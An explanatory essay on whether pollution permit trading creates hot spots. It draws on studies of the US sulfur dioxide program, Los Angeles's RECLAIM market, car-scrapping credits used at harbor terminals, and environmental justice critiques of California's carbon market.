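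If western coal had not been able to reach the dirtiest plants, more of them would probably have bought permits instead. The Baldwin power station in Illinois did buy permits, but because miners and state legislators opposed a switch from local high-sulfur coal. Its owner, Illinois Power, started to build a scrubber, then stopped and used permits. Over the first phase, the company emitted 44 percent more than its allocation. Its purchases made up more than two thirds of all the permits that companies used to exceed their own allocations in any year. Switching to low-sulfur coal cut Baldwin's emissions by about 90 percent, but the company did not do this until around the start of the second phase. The program was lucky that no other plant avoided cuts on that scale by buying permits.

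To protect the mines that produced high-sulfur coal, Congress also gave 3.5 million bonus permits to plants that chose scrubbers in the first phase. Only about 10 percent of the units installed them, but scrubbers accounted for 28 percent of the cuts. Without the bonus, some of those plants would have found another method cheaper. A law without trading might have targeted the same plants. Burtraw and Swift mention bills from the 1980s that would have required scrubbers at the 50 largest emitters, at a cost of about $7 billion a year.

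### The same cap without trades

Comparing pollution under the program with past pollution cannot separate the effect of trading from the effect of the cap. Measuring the effect of trading requires a comparison with equal cuts. In the earlier example of two plants, the town's concentration was 120 parts per billion before the cap and 88 after the trade, and it would have been 72 with equal cuts. The air after the trade was therefore 27 percent cleaner than before the cap, with no new hot spot, but trading left it 22 percent dirtier than equal cuts would have.

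Researchers have to estimate what would have happened without trades. Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017) did this for 2002, the third year of the second phase, in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*. They assumed that without trading each unit would have emitted the amount covered by its 2002 permits plus any permits it drew from its own bank. Total emissions are 10.2 million tons in both cases, so only their location differs. They ran both cases through an updated version of Muller and Mendelsohn's damage model and valued each death at 6 million dollars.

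Actual emissions did 119.9 billion dollars of damage, while emissions without trading would have done 117.8 billion. The trades added about 2.1 billion dollars of damage, or 1.8 percent, and 386 deaths. Trading increased damage in every version of the estimate. Using a lower value of 2 million dollars per death reduces the extra damage to 750 million, and using a different estimate of how deadly the particles are raises the extra damage to 3.4 billion and the extra deaths to 638.

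The harm came from permits moving east. Sellers were more often in thinly populated areas west of the Mississippi, and buyers were in the Midwest and East, especially Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia. The damage from sulfur dioxide rose by 5 to 10 percent in central and eastern Pennsylvania, northern Virginia and most of Maryland. In most counties the concentration of fine particles rose by less than half a microgram per cubic meter. Fewer than ten counties, in and around Pittsburgh, Washington and Baltimore, each had more than $50 million of extra damage. Because the increase in pollution was small and spread over a great many people, a search for places where the air had become unacceptable could easily miss it.

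Low-sulfur western coal also explains this shift. It costs more the farther a railroad has to carry it, so cutting emissions costs more in the East, where more people live downwind. An earlier draft of the study, *The Market for Sulfur Dioxide Allowances* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2015), says that trading would have reduced damage if cuts had cost less in the East. The same geography that led to large cuts in the Midwest in the 1990s thus made eastern plants the natural buyers of permits once the whole country could trade. The trading boundary that Congress left out would have stopped many of these sales.

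*The social cost of trading* (Henry, Muller and Mendelsohn, 2011) reached a similar result for 2000 to 2007. Using conservative values for the risk of death, it estimates that trading caused 0.8 to 1.1 billion dollars more damage a year than the initial allocation of permits would have. That is close to the 750 million dollars that Chan and colleagues estimate for 2002 with their lower value of a life. Compared with a uniform rule, the extra damage is 1.5 to 1.9 billion dollars a year.

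Chan and colleagues also compared trading with a uniform emission rate and found trading slightly better. For 761 older coal-fired units, which emitted about 7 million tons in 2002, they calculated the effect of a single rate that produced the same total. Damage would have been $170 million higher, with 25 more deaths, and compliance would have cost about $200 million more. But the units' own permits covered only 5 million tons, and they had bought about two thirds of the rest from other units. The uniform-rate total includes those purchased tons, so the comparison leaves out most of the shift in emissions from west to east. This may also explain why Henry and colleagues found the opposite.

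Chan and colleagues warn against comparing the 200 million dollars that trading saved on compliance with the 2.1 billion in extra damage, because the savings cover 761 units in a single year while the damage covers every unit in the program. They consider 200 million a lower bound, because they left out the value of banking and because the cap on these units would have become stricter over time.

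### Which total to hold fixed

Keeping total emissions the same with and without trading is also a choice, and it probably makes trading look better than it was. The no-trade case assumes that units that burned gas or had modern controls emitted as much as their permits allowed. But a gas-fired power station would not have released more sulfur just because it couldn't sell its permits. According to the 2015 draft, newer coal units and units that burned other fuels emitted 950,000 tons less than their permits allowed in 2002, about 9 percent of the total. Without trading, many of those permits would have gone unused and the air would have been cleaner.

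Burtraw and Mansur ran into the same problem in their simulation of 1995 and 2005. Equipment and fuel options come in fixed steps, so a plant that has to comply alone often cuts more than it needs to. When they banned trades and kept permit allocations fixed, emissions fell from 11.9 to 10.8 million tons in 1995 and from 10.0 to 8.8 million in 2005. To isolate the effect of location, they gave plants more permits in the no-trade case until total emissions roughly matched. This adjustment also has a political justification, because a law without trading might have had a looser cap.

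With the totals matched, they found that trading made people healthier, a gain worth 566 million dollars in 1995 and 124 million in 2005. In the 1995 simulation, trading raised emissions in Ohio, Indiana and Kentucky and lowered them in Georgia, Alabama and North Carolina. Ohio's health losses came to 95 million dollars, while New York gained 62 million and received slightly less acid deposition.

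There are two reasons to trust this result less than the later ones. First, the simulation assumed the cheapest possible trades, but utilities made different ones. For example, Pennsylvania emitted less with trading in the simulation, but by 2002 its plants were among the main buyers of permits. Second, total emissions were not quite the same with and without trading. In the results table, trading lowers national emissions by 152,000 tons in 1995, a little over 1 percent. Burtraw and Mansur say that this biases the comparison against trading, but a lower total should make trading look better. Even at 2 million dollars per death, the estimates of Chan and colleagues imply average damage of about 4,500 dollars a ton. At that rate, 152,000 fewer tons are worth almost 700 million dollars, more than the whole health gain for 1995. The health gain for 2005 is also smaller than the value of that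 year's difference in emissions.

| Study | Years and units | Trading compared with | Effect of trading on yearly health damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burtraw and Mansur | 1995 and 2005, simulated cheapest trades | No trading, nearly the same total | $566 million lower in 1995, $124 million lower in 2005 |
| Henry and colleagues | 2000 to 2007 | The initial allocation of permits | $0.8 to $1.1 billion higher |
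| Henry and colleagues | 2000 to 2007 | A uniform rule | $1.5 to $1.9 billion higher |
| Chan and colleagues | 2002, 761 older coal-fired units | One emission rate for all, same total | $170 million lower |
| Chan and colleagues | 2002, all units | Each unit's own permits, same total | $2.1 billion higher |

The studies of real trades agree that trading permits caused more harm than if each unit had kept its own. But even at $2.1 billion a year, the extra harm is only 2 to 4 percent of the benefits that Schmalensee and Stavins report. They conclude that the program produced no significant hot spots.

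### New York's attempts to stop sales upwind

New York acted before these estimates were available. After the state sued the EPA in 1993, its Assembly passed a bill to restrict permit sales by New York utilities. In April 1998 the state announced that the Long Island Lighting Company had agreed not to sell permits for use in 15 states that New York blamed for its acid rain. A stricter state law, passed in 2000, made New York utilities forfeit the full price of any permit they sold that ended up in one of 14 upwind states. A federal appeals court struck the law down in 2003 because it interfered with the nationwide trading that Congress had set up.

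The restrictions would have done little for New York's air even if they had survived, because a utility in Ohio that couldn't buy a permit from Long Island could buy an identical one from Georgia and emit just as much. If Burtraw and Mansur were right, the state was also mistaken about the overall effect of trading, since cuts in other states would have more than made up for the extra tons from the Ohio Valley.

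### The court ruling against interstate trading

By the late 1990s, regulators knew that much deeper cuts were needed to control fine particles, but the 1990 law did not let the EPA tighten the cap. A bill to tighten it died in Congress in March 2005. Two months later the agency issued the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which covered eastern states whose emissions helped push other states' air above the fine-particle standard. Power stations there would have to surrender about three permits for each ton instead of one, a crude trading ratio that made a ton count for more in the East, where it did more harm. Because utilities could save old permits for use under the new rule, permit prices rose. They averaged 273 dollars in the EPA's 2004 auction and 703 dollars in 2005, and went above 1,200 dollars later that year, partly because hurricanes and damaged rail lines had disrupted fuel supplies.

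North Carolina and several other states and utilities sued in 2006. The Clean Air Act requires each state to prevent emissions that keep another state from meeting air-quality standards, and the states argued that unlimited trading was inconsistent with this duty. A plant upwind of North Carolina could comply by buying permits from plants whose smoke never reached the state. In July 2008 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed and threw out the whole rule, holding that the EPA could not ignore the relationship between where pollution is emitted and where it ends up. The price of a permit fell from $315 to $115 that day. In December the court let the rule stay in force until the EPA could replace it.

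The replacement, the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule of 2011, gave each state its own cap and allowed only limited trading across state lines. In effect, this made each state a zone and raised the usual problem of how to divide the cap among zones. The EPA divided it partly by comparing what cuts would cost in each state, and opponents sued over that too. The appeals court struck the rule down in 2012, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2014 and accepted the use of costs. The rule took effect in 2015.

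State caps don't rule out hot spots, because plants in the same state can still trade and a state can be hundreds of miles across. But they stop the sales from west to east that account for most of the damage in the estimates for 2002. They also removed most of the demand for the old national permits. In the EPA's 2012 auction, a permit for immediate use sold for 56 cents. Schmalensee and Stavins call the state caps the death knell of the national market, although they add that the market's success may already have weakened the case for it, since there was less to gain from trading once the plants that could cut emissions cheaply had done so.

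Congress has never repealed the 1990 program, so a power station must still surrender a national permit for every ton of sulfur dioxide it emits. The national cap now has little effect, because power stations emitted only 5.1 million tons in 2010, far below the 8.95 million it allows, and American emissions have fallen much further since then. Congress had relied on a single national permit price to restrict emissions, but most of the restriction now comes from limits on particular states and plants.

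## Checking for hot spots: RECLAIM in Los Angeles

RECLAIM, the Regional Clean Air Incentives Market, has capped pollution from refineries, power stations and factories around Los Angeles since 1994. The area had more than 13 million people at the 1990 census and lies in a warm, sunny, poorly ventilated basin where smog builds up. A trade could easily worsen the air in a crowded neighborhood, so the local regulator, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, divided the market into two zones. *What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?* (Fowlie, Holland and Mansur, 2012) compared the market with conventional rules and found that it lowered emissions, with no significant difference by neighborhood income or race. Later studies of RECLAIM measured who breathes the pollution in different ways, and their findings did not all agree.

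### One pound, one year and two zones

The 2011 working version of the Fowlie study includes a short history of the market. In 1989 the district adopted strict rules for industrial sources, which firms fiercely opposed as too expensive. A year later Congress required areas with extreme ozone pollution, which in practice meant Los Angeles, to use economic incentives. The district then replaced more than 40 of its rules with one market. The market covered 392 facilities, almost all those that emitted at least four tons of nitrogen oxides or sulfur oxides a year. They released over 65 percent of the nitrogen oxides from the region's stationary sources (everything except vehicles). Smaller facilities stayed under command-and-control rules.

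The district mainly targeted nitrogen oxides, which form when fuel burns at high temperatures and help to produce ozone and fine particles. A RECLAIM credit lets its holder emit one pound of a capped pollutant within a particular 12-month period. The district gave firms free credits for every year through 2010, based on their past fuel use and their equipment. It cut the yearly total of nitrogen oxide credits by more than 70 percent over the first ten years, so by the end of 2003 the cap had fallen to the level that the old rules were supposed to achieve by 2010.

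Firms could not bank credits, as utilities did with sulfur permits. An unused credit simply expired.

Facilities in the coastal zone may buy credits only from other coastal facilities, while inland facilities may buy from either zone. Emissions can therefore move inland from the coast but not the other way, which protects the coast, where pollution was more severe. The rule doesn't restrict trades within a zone. About 70 percent of the RECLAIM facilities that Fowlie and her coauthors studied held coastal credits, so most of the market was in one zone, where credits could go to any neighborhood.

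Lejano and Hirose reported in 2005 that, in the first years of the market, firms in Wilmington, a low-income community, bought enough credits to raise local concentrations of nitrogen oxides above what they would have been without trading. Fowlie and colleagues take the finding seriously but doubt that it proves much. The study covers one community and stops in 1996. Lejano and Hirose also assumed that without trading each firm would have emitted what its own credits allowed, but conventional rules might well have allowed more.

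### The surplus and the price spike

The district issued more credits than firms needed at first, probably to win political support, and the cap did not bind until 1999. District economists had predicted that credits for nitrogen oxides would cost about 577 dollars a ton in 1995 and 1,100 dollars in 1999. The price was about 2,000 dollars in January 2000. By March 2001 it was over 120,000 dollars, or about 60 dollars a pound.

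The cause was California's electricity crisis. Power stations in the region ran much harder than usual and emitted more than their credits allowed, just after the surplus had disappeared. Firms could not bank credits, so they had none left from the early years to sell. Some electricity producers may also have deliberately overpaid for credits so that they could charge more for power. Fowlie and her coauthors cite evidence of this from Kolstad and Wolak (2003).

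In May 2001 the district removed 14 power producers from the market, and they did not return until 2007. The district charged them 15,000 dollars for each ton above their allocation, an eighth of the peak credit price, and ordered them to install the best available controls by the end of 2004. By 2002 the price had fallen below 2,000 dollars, and the district worried that credits were too cheap to make anyone install controls. In 2004 it cut the credits for 2007 to 2011 by a further 20 percent.

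### Similar plants under ordinary rules

For years, people disagreed about whether RECLAIM had reduced pollution because they made different assumptions about what emissions would have been without it. The district assumed that the old rules would have cut emissions along the same path as the cap, so it regularly concluded that the market was doing at least as well. In 2002 the EPA rejected that assumption and concluded that the market had achieved far less than the old rules would have.

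Fowlie and her coauthors avoided both forecasts by looking at facilities that had stayed under ordinary rules. About 10,000 facilities in California report their emissions to the state. For each RECLAIM facility, they chose the three others in the same narrow industry whose emissions before the program were closest to its own. All three were in counties that violated the ozone standard in the early 1990s. They used the average change in emissions at those three to estimate how the RECLAIM facility's emissions would have changed without trading.

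The average RECLAIM facility emitted 101.8 tons of nitrogen oxides a year before the program and 30.8 tons a year in 2004 and 2005, a fall of 71 tons. Average emissions at comparable facilities outside the program fell by about 50 tons, from 102.8 to 53.0. Emissions at RECLAIM facilities therefore fell by about 21 tons more, close to the matched estimate of 20.6 tons.

The study describes this as a 20 percent reduction, measured against what the facilities emitted before the program. Without trading, they would have emitted about 51 tons each in 2004 and 2005, so their actual 31 tons were about 40 percent below that. When each facility's proportional change counts equally, so that a few refineries can't dominate the result, the reduction is about 22 percent.

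The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Leaving out the power stations that the district had removed lowers the estimate to 14 tons. Also matching facilities on neighborhood race and income gives 18 tons, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero. About a third of RECLAIM facilities and over half of the others did not report emissions in at least one year, often because they had closed. Filling in the missing emissions makes the estimates somewhat smaller, but they remain statistically significant.

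Two further checks support the method. Emissions from small Los Angeles facilities that were exempt from RECLAIM changed almost exactly as they did at similar facilities elsewhere in California, so the region did not explain the difference in emissions. The results also held when the study dropped the control facilities in the Los Angeles area, where any production that RECLAIM drove away would most likely have gone.

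The comparison is still with the rules that other districts enforced. Without RECLAIM, Los Angeles might have enforced stricter ones, because its 1989 rules were unusually ambitious. Fowlie and her coauthors point out that federal law required ozone to fall at similar rates across California's polluted areas, but their comparison doesn't show what the 1989 rules would have done.

### Finding no difference between neighborhoods

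To see who benefited, Fowlie and her coauthors drew circles with radii of half a mile, one mile and two miles around each facility and used the 1990 census to describe the people inside. On average, every group lived near facilities that emitted less than they would have without trading. Within one mile, the average reduction was 34 tons for white residents, 14 tons for Black residents and 9 tons for Hispanic residents. It was 49 tons for high-income households and 7 tons for low-income households.

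A few very large facilities can produce gaps like these by chance, so the study also tested whether the effect of trading varied with a neighborhood's income or with the share of its residents who were Black or Hispanic. For the full period, it found no statistically significant relationship with either.

A result like this can mean that there was no difference, or that the data were too noisy to reveal one. The reported estimates suggest a lot of noise. For two facilities whose neighborhoods differ by 20 percentage points in their share of Black and Hispanic residents, the simplest version of the test estimates that trading cut emissions by 19 tons less at the facility with the larger share. That gap is roughly as large as the program's average effect. The standard error implies a 95 percent range from a cut 5 tons larger to one 42 tons smaller, which is consistent with both equal treatment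 and a large disadvantage.

Large facilities tended to make larger cuts, and the best estimate falls from 19 tons to 9 once the study accounts for size. That adjustment makes sense for testing whether firms treated similar plants differently depending on who lived nearby, but less sense for judging whether residents got equally large improvements, since a family beside a small factory gets a small improvement whatever the reason.

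The study also found that a very small share of the affected census block groups, areas of roughly 1,500 people, had higher emissions within two miles under trading than they would have had under ordinary rules. These block groups were slightly whiter and richer than average, with an average household income of $52,000 compared with $47,000.

### Following the wind

A circle is a crude estimate of where pollution goes. It gives every place inside the radius the same transfer coefficient and every place outside a coefficient of zero. Wind and hills shape real plumes, and in Los Angeles the hilltops tend to be richer than the low ground, where pollution may settle.

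Grainger and Ruangmas (2018), in *Who Wins from Emissions Trading?*, kept the matching method but replaced the circles with a computer model of the wind. They ran the model twice for each day of 1990 to estimate how each facility's emissions spread over a grid of squares about one kilometer wide, and described each facility by the people its plume reached. They left out power producers because ordinary rules had governed them for part of the period.

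This time they found demographic differences. For each additional percentage point in the poverty rate of the population a facility's plume reached, the reduction from trading was 14.6 tons smaller, holding race and ethnicity constant. Holding poverty constant, the reduction was 2.5 tons smaller for each additional point in the Hispanic share and 4 tons smaller for each additional point in the Black share. Most neighborhoods still had less pollution than under ordinary rules, but some had more, and the worst-affected were mostly in southern Los Angeles County.

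The direction of the poverty result is easier to trust than its exact size, because 14.6 tons is about as large as the whole average reduction at facilities other than power stations. A plume that drifts across much of the basin reaches many different neighborhoods, so poverty rates probably differ much less between plumes than between circles, which would make one percentage point a large difference.

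The wind model doesn't include the reactions in sunlight that turn nitrogen oxides into ozone, and models disagree about how far the gas itself travels. In the model Grainger and Ruangmas used, a good deal of it reaches places 50 miles from the source, while in the one Lejano and Hirose used for Wilmington, it tapers off within 3 miles.

### Ranking everyone's exposure

These studies compare emissions cuts at facilities near poor people with cuts at other facilities. Mansur and Sheriff's 2020 conference paper, *On the measurement of environmental inequality*, instead adds up the emissions from every RECLAIM facility within 3 kilometers of each person's home.

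This can change the answer. Suppose two large plants emit 100 tons each and a small one emits 20. Each large plant has four rich neighborhoods within range, and one poor neighborhood is within range of all three plants. If we look at each plant separately, the large ones seem to be in mostly rich areas and the small one in a poor area, so there is no sign of unfairness. But the poor neighborhood is within range of 220 tons of emissions, and each rich neighborhood is within range of 100.

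Mansur and Sheriff then compare whole distributions of exposure, because an average can hide a hot spot. They ask which policy a person would choose without knowing which resident they would be. Suppose four neighborhoods of equal size have exposures of 40, 20, 10 and 10 tons under one policy, and 50, 10, 5 and 5 under another. Starting with the most exposed neighborhood, the running totals are 40, 60, 70 and 80 for the first policy and 50, 60, 65 and 70 for the second. If one policy's running total were never higher and sometimes lower, anyone who dislikes both pollution and inequality would prefer it. Here the first policy has lower exposure in the worst-off neighborhood and the second has lower total exposure, so the choice depends on how much weight the worst-off neighborhood gets.

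To settle such cases, the paper calculates the equal exposure that would be as bad as the actual, unequal one:

*E* = (1/*k*) ln(average of eᵏˣ).

Here *x* is a person's exposure, and a higher *k* gives more weight to the most exposed people. With *k* at 0.0125, the first policy is as bad as exposing everyone to 21.0 tons and the second is as bad as exposing everyone to 19.9, so the second is better. With *k* at 0.05, the figures are 24.2 and 28.2 tons, so the first is better.

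This formula was not needed to compare the policies for RECLAIM, because the running totals for every racial and income group in the paper were lower under trading than under the estimated command-and-control rules. Every group would therefore have chosen trading. The table gives average exposures, in tons a year, for people who lived near a RECLAIM facility, using the 1990 census.

| Group | Before the program | Ordinary rules in 2004–05 (estimated) | RECLAIM in 2004–05 | Reduction due to trading |
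|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 83.5 | 41.7 | 18.8 | 55% |
| Hispanic | 81.0 | 47.6 | 27.6 | 42% |
| Black | 49.2 | 31.3 | 12.2 | 61% |
| Below the poverty line | 71.0 | 40.8 | 22.6 | 45% |
| Above twice the poverty line | 82.1 | 43.5 | 20.7 | 52% |
| Everyone | 79.1 | 42.9 | 21.4 | 50% |

The groups rank in the same order in the last column as in the results from the wind model. Trading cut exposure most for Black residents, less for Hispanic residents than for white ones, and less for the poor than for people with higher incomes. White residents had the worst exposures before the program, and Hispanic residents had the worst under it. The gains were fairly even in tons, from 19 for Black residents to 23 for white ones. The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Mansur and Sheriff emphasize that every group gained, while Grainger and Ruangmas emphasize that some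 gained less than others.

Most of the gain came from lower total emissions, so it doesn't show that trading put the remaining pollution in good places. Mansur and Sheriff try to separate the effect of location from the effect of lower emissions by measuring inequality as *E* minus average exposure. By that measure, inequality was 5.4 tons under ordinary rules and 2.0 under RECLAIM, and they conclude that trading spread pollution more equally.

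That conclusion depends on how the two policies are made comparable. The method subtracts the same number of tons from everybody, but stricter ordinary rules would more likely have cut each facility's emissions by some percentage. Halving every exposure would lower the measure to about a quarter, or 1.3 tons, which is less than RECLAIM's 2.0. Facility emissions were also more uneven under RECLAIM, with a standard deviation 3.8 times the average, compared with 3.0 times under the estimated rules. Some of this gap may come from the method, since averaging three matched facilities smooths out individual differences. Still, the figures suggest that trading concentrated the remaining pollution, though the total was much smaller.

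Lower total emissions were enough to prevent new extremes. Nearby emissions in the most exposed areas were about 4,000 tons a year before the program and just over 1,000 under it. The largest source emitted about 1,040 tons under RECLAIM, compared with an estimated 1,700 under ordinary rules.

Mansur and Sheriff suggest several reasons why total emissions were lower under the market. Cheaper compliance may have made a stricter cap politically possible. A cap also rewards a firm for producing less, while ordinary rules usually limit only emissions per unit of output. And the law limits how strict ordinary rules can be, because regulators have to consider what each source can afford.

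### Why the results differ

The choice between emissions and exposure explains only part of the disagreement. Mansur and Sheriff repeated their analysis with the wind model from Grainger and Ruangmas, and every group still did better under RECLAIM. Their maps show that the most exposed areas under either method tend to be whiter, richer neighborhoods along the coast, which is why the choice of model made little difference to that result.

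Power stations also matter because they produced about a quarter of the RECLAIM facilities' emissions before the program. Grainger and Ruangmas say that the results on race and income depend critically on whether they are included. Fowlie and her coauthors included them in their main estimate for the full period. Mansur and Sheriff say that they left out the 14 power producers, but their 212 facilities, which emitted an average of 102 tons before the program, match the Fowlie sample that includes them. If Mansur and Sheriff's sample does include the power stations, that could explain some of the remaining difference.

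The studies also define fairness differently. Income and race overlap in Los Angeles, so comparing all Hispanic residents with all white residents can give a different answer from comparing only those who are equally poor. Residents who want to know what happened to their own neighborhood need a map of the places where emissions rose instead, but the circles and the wind model differ on how many such places exist and where they are.

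None of the studies measured the ozone or fine particles that people breathed. Emissions of nitrogen oxides are an imperfect stand-in, partly because they can raise or lower ozone, which also complicates damage-based ratios. A neighborhood that seems to have lost from trading could have had less ozone as a result, while its residents breathed more nitrogen oxides.

### Back to limits on each source

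The district has decided to replace the market for nitrogen oxides anyway. According to South Coast AQMD's *RECLAIM Transition*, the district's 2016 air plan and a state law, Assembly Bill 617, put RECLAIM facilities on a faster schedule to install the best available retrofit controls. California defines these by the largest emission reduction each type of source can achieve, after considering energy, environmental and economic effects. Under RECLAIM a refinery could buy credits instead of installing such equipment, so requiring every facility to install it removes much of the reason to trade. The district doesn't mention hot spots in its explanation.

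Ending RECLAIM has been slow. LexBlog's *SCAQMD's Historic RECLAIM Program Sunset Faces Questions on the Horizon* (2019) explains that the district must first work out what controls are feasible for each kind of source before it can write new limits. The hardest problem is facility expansion. A firm that adds a new source must offset that source's emissions. Inside RECLAIM it can use its RECLAIM credits, but outside it must buy a different kind of credit from firms that have closed or cut emissions more than required. In 2019 the open market had only 0.4 tons a day of these credits for nitrogen oxides, while RECLAIM facilities had historically needed about 0.5 tons a day.

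The market was still operating in February 2026, when South Coast AQMD's *Hybrid Stationary Source Committee Meeting* (2026) reported that it had 220 facilities at the end of the 2024 compliance year, eight fewer than a year earlier. They emitted 4,258 tons of nitrogen oxides, 20 percent below the cap, and 96 percent of them held enough credits. Credits for 2026 sold for an average of 37,000 dollars a ton during 2025, above the 15,000 dollars at which the district's rules call for a review of the program. The price has been above that level since 2021. The district's board reviewed the market in 2022 and left it unchanged, and staff recommended no further review this time.

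South Coast AQMD staff have reported monthly since late 2018 on their talks with the EPA and the state about the rules for new sources. In March 2026 the district had no working group meeting planned and said it would reconvene the group when there was something to report.

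## Judging who bears the pollution

Neighborhood groups in Los Angeles objected to pollution trading long before economists measured who had gained from RECLAIM. Their case comes from the environmental justice movement, which grew out of the American civil rights movement and opposes the concentration of polluting sites in poor and minority neighborhoods. *What is Good for the Market, Can be Bad for the Health* (Razon, 1999) dates the movement's national prominence to 1982, when residents of Warren County, North Carolina, protested against a dump for contaminated oil in an area that was 85 percent Black. A year later, federal investigators studied four southeastern communities with hazardous waste landfills and found that three had Black majorities.

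Kaswan, a law professor who thinks cap-and-trade can be made fairer, sorts out the environmental justice movement's objections in *Environmental Justice and Domestic Climate Change Policy* (2008). Critics say that trades can push pollution into poor neighborhoods, that trading ignores existing unequal exposure, and that a cap on carbon overlooks the other pollutants emitted with it. They also object that residents lose their say and that nobody should sell a right to pollute. These claims need separate answers, because evidence that refutes one may not bear on another.

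### Trades that send pollution to poor neighborhoods

Food & Water Watch's *Paying to Pollute* (2017), a campaign report written with Greenaction, argues that the firms most willing to buy credits can maintain or even increase their emissions. Since polluting plants already cluster in poor and minority neighborhoods, the people living near the buyers' plants will often be poor.

But plants that sell permits can be in poor neighborhoods too. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng (2020), in *Do Environmental Markets Cause Environmental Injustice?*, reply that the outcome depends on where pollution is cheapest to cut. In the two-plant example, both plants start at 100 tons, and trading brings A, which can cut more cheaply, down to 40 and B down to 80. If each plant pollutes only its own neighborhood, the air improves in both, but B now emits 40 tons more than A. The poor therefore end up with dirtier air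 than the other neighborhood if they live beside B, and cleaner air if they live beside A.

A market's effect on B's neighbors also depends on the rules it replaces. Suppose those rules made B cut 70 tons and A only 10. A market with the same 120-ton cap would raise B's emissions from 30 tons to 80. If the rules had instead made A cut 70 tons and B only 10, the same market would lower B's emissions from 90 tons to 80. Researchers rarely observe how much it costs each plant to cut emissions, so Hernandez-Cortes and Meng conclude that the direction of the change is hard to predict and has to be measured afterwards.

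The evidence so far is mixed and doesn't show that trading always or never hurts the poor. RECLAIM lowered exposure for every group, though by different amounts, while sulfur trades moved pollution toward the more crowded East.

### Old cars and tanker fumes

Another trading program in Los Angeles did let firms keep polluting a particular neighborhood. Drury, Belliveau and colleagues (1999), in *Pollution Trading and Environmental Injustice*, called the city's trading policy a "failed experiment". Drury was the legal director of Communities for a Better Environment, which challenged the program.

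The program, Rule 1610, began in 1993 and let companies earn credits by buying and scrapping old cars, based on the pollution the cars would have caused. The cars had to be models from before 1981, run well enough to reach the scrapyard and have at least three years of use left. Rule 1142 of 1991 required oil companies to use equipment that captures about 95 percent of the vapors that escape when tankers load. According to Razon, the equipment would have cost each company about 5 million dollars. The air district let five oil companies use credits from scrapped cars in place of the equipment.

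Both rules counted tons of volatile organic compounds, gases that help form ozone. Ozone forms as polluted air drifts across the region, so a ton from the harbor and a ton from scattered cars may have roughly the same effect on ozone. But tanker vapors also contain benzene, which causes cancer, and they escaped beside San Pedro and Wilmington, near the port. Suppose a terminal bought 95 tons of car credits instead of capturing 95 tons of vapor a year. If the cars had driven evenly over the region's 6,600 square miles, a harbor district of 20 square miles would lose about 0.3 tons of exhaust and keep the 95 tons of vapor.

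In July 1997, Communities for a Better Environment filed a civil rights complaint with the EPA, arguing that the burden fell on a mostly Latino population. Agencies that receive federal money may not use methods that have a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. Razon describes the complaint as the first use of these civil rights rules against the distributional effects of emissions trading. The group also sued the companies under the Clean Air Act. One company settled, and courts dismissed the cases against two others.

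Even for ozone, the credits may have overstated how much pollution the program prevented. Resources for the Future's *Will Speeding the Retirement of Old Cars Improve Air Quality?* points out that nobody can observe what a scrapped car would have emitted, and that its owner's next car pollutes too. In February 1999, the EPA told the district that its 1997 version of the rule did not ensure that the old cars' emissions were eliminated. That month the district tightened its requirements for destroying engine parts. The EPA said it would not reject the rule on environmental justice grounds until it had finished revising its own policy.

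Economists have no reason to defend these trades, which fail the test for one-for-one trading because benzene from a tanker harms different people than exhaust from a car across town. A local limit on vapors at each terminal would have prevented the problem. The Center for Progressive Reform, a group of scholars who favor stronger regulation, likewise blames failures on trading toxic substances without effective limits on local concentrations. In April 1997, South Coast AQMD staff proposed wording to clarify that car credits could not be used to meet federal standards for toxic pollutants, and said this had always been the intent. South Coast AQMD's *Regulation XVI* still lists the scrapping rule, last amended in 2019.

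### Inequality that was already there

A permit market can also leave poor neighborhoods with the dirtiest air, even if it doesn't make that air any dirtier. Kaswan calls market systems "distribution-neutral" because they are designed to reduce total pollution, and cites Lily Chinn's *Can the Market Be Fair and Efficient?* (1999) on the conflict between efficiency and fairness.

Conventional rules often have the same weakness. If every plant cuts its emissions by 40 percent, a family beside five plants still breathes five times as much plant pollution as a family beside one. Kaswan also acknowledges that a cap can be stricter than conventional rules because it is cheaper to meet, and that it still limits total emissions when output grows.

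These advantages disappear if the cap is too loose. In RECLAIM's early years, control equipment cost about 50 times as much as the credits a firm could buy instead, according to figures from Drury and colleagues that Kaswan cites. After the district ordered power stations to install controls, their emissions fell by 85 percent from 2000 to 2002. That figure overstates the order's effect, because 2000 was the year of the electricity crisis, and Kaswan notes that the stations generated less electricity afterwards. Still, the drop supports the critics' point that a direct order makes cuts at a particular plant more certain than a market does.

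Permits can also raise money for the neighborhoods around polluting plants. California auctions many of its carbon permits, and by law at least 35 percent of the proceeds must go to disadvantaged communities. YES! Magazine's *Can California's Cap and Trade Actually Address Environmental Justice?* reported in 2020 that the actual share was almost 60 percent, or about $3 billion since 2014. Some of the money paid San Joaquin Valley residents up to $9,500 each to trade in old cars for cleaner ones. That program replaced about 3,000 cars and did not exempt anyone from capturing benzene. Food & Water Watch sees such money as a way to entice poor communities to accept the market. The money reduces pollution beside a refinery only if the state spends it there.

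### Other pollutants from the same chimney

The Center for Progressive Reform grants that, in theory, it doesn't matter where most greenhouse gases are cut. But a refinery that buys carbon permits instead of burning less fuel also keeps releasing co-pollutants such as soot, nitrogen oxides and toxic gases.

Kaswan describes two ways permit trading could harm a plant's neighbors. The plant might buy permits and pollute more, creating a hot spot. Or it might pollute as much as before, so that its neighbors miss an improvement they would have had if every plant had to cut. Existing limits on soot and nitrogen oxides offer some protection against hot spots but none against the missed improvement, because a plant that already meets those limits can legally keep its emissions unchanged.

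Offsets make this worse. An offset is a credit for cutting carbon outside the capped sectors, for example by protecting a forest. Until 2020, California let companies cover up to 8 percent of their emissions with offsets. Alicia Rivera, an organizer in Wilmington, told YES! Magazine that she struggles to explain this to residents: "The refinery gets credit, but in Wilmington, they haven't reduced anything."

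### Two studies of California's carbon market

California's carbon market began in 2013 under a 2006 climate law. It covers about 450 companies and other entities that account for 85 percent of the state's emissions. A factory, refinery or power station had to join if it emitted at least 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases, in any year from 2009 to 2012.

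Cushing and colleagues (2018), in *PLoS Medicine*, compared the covered facilities' emissions in 2011 and 2012 with those from 2013 to 2015. More than half of the facilities emitted more greenhouse gas within the state after trading began, and the increases were more common in disadvantaged neighborhoods. Some activists saw the study as confirming their earlier warnings.

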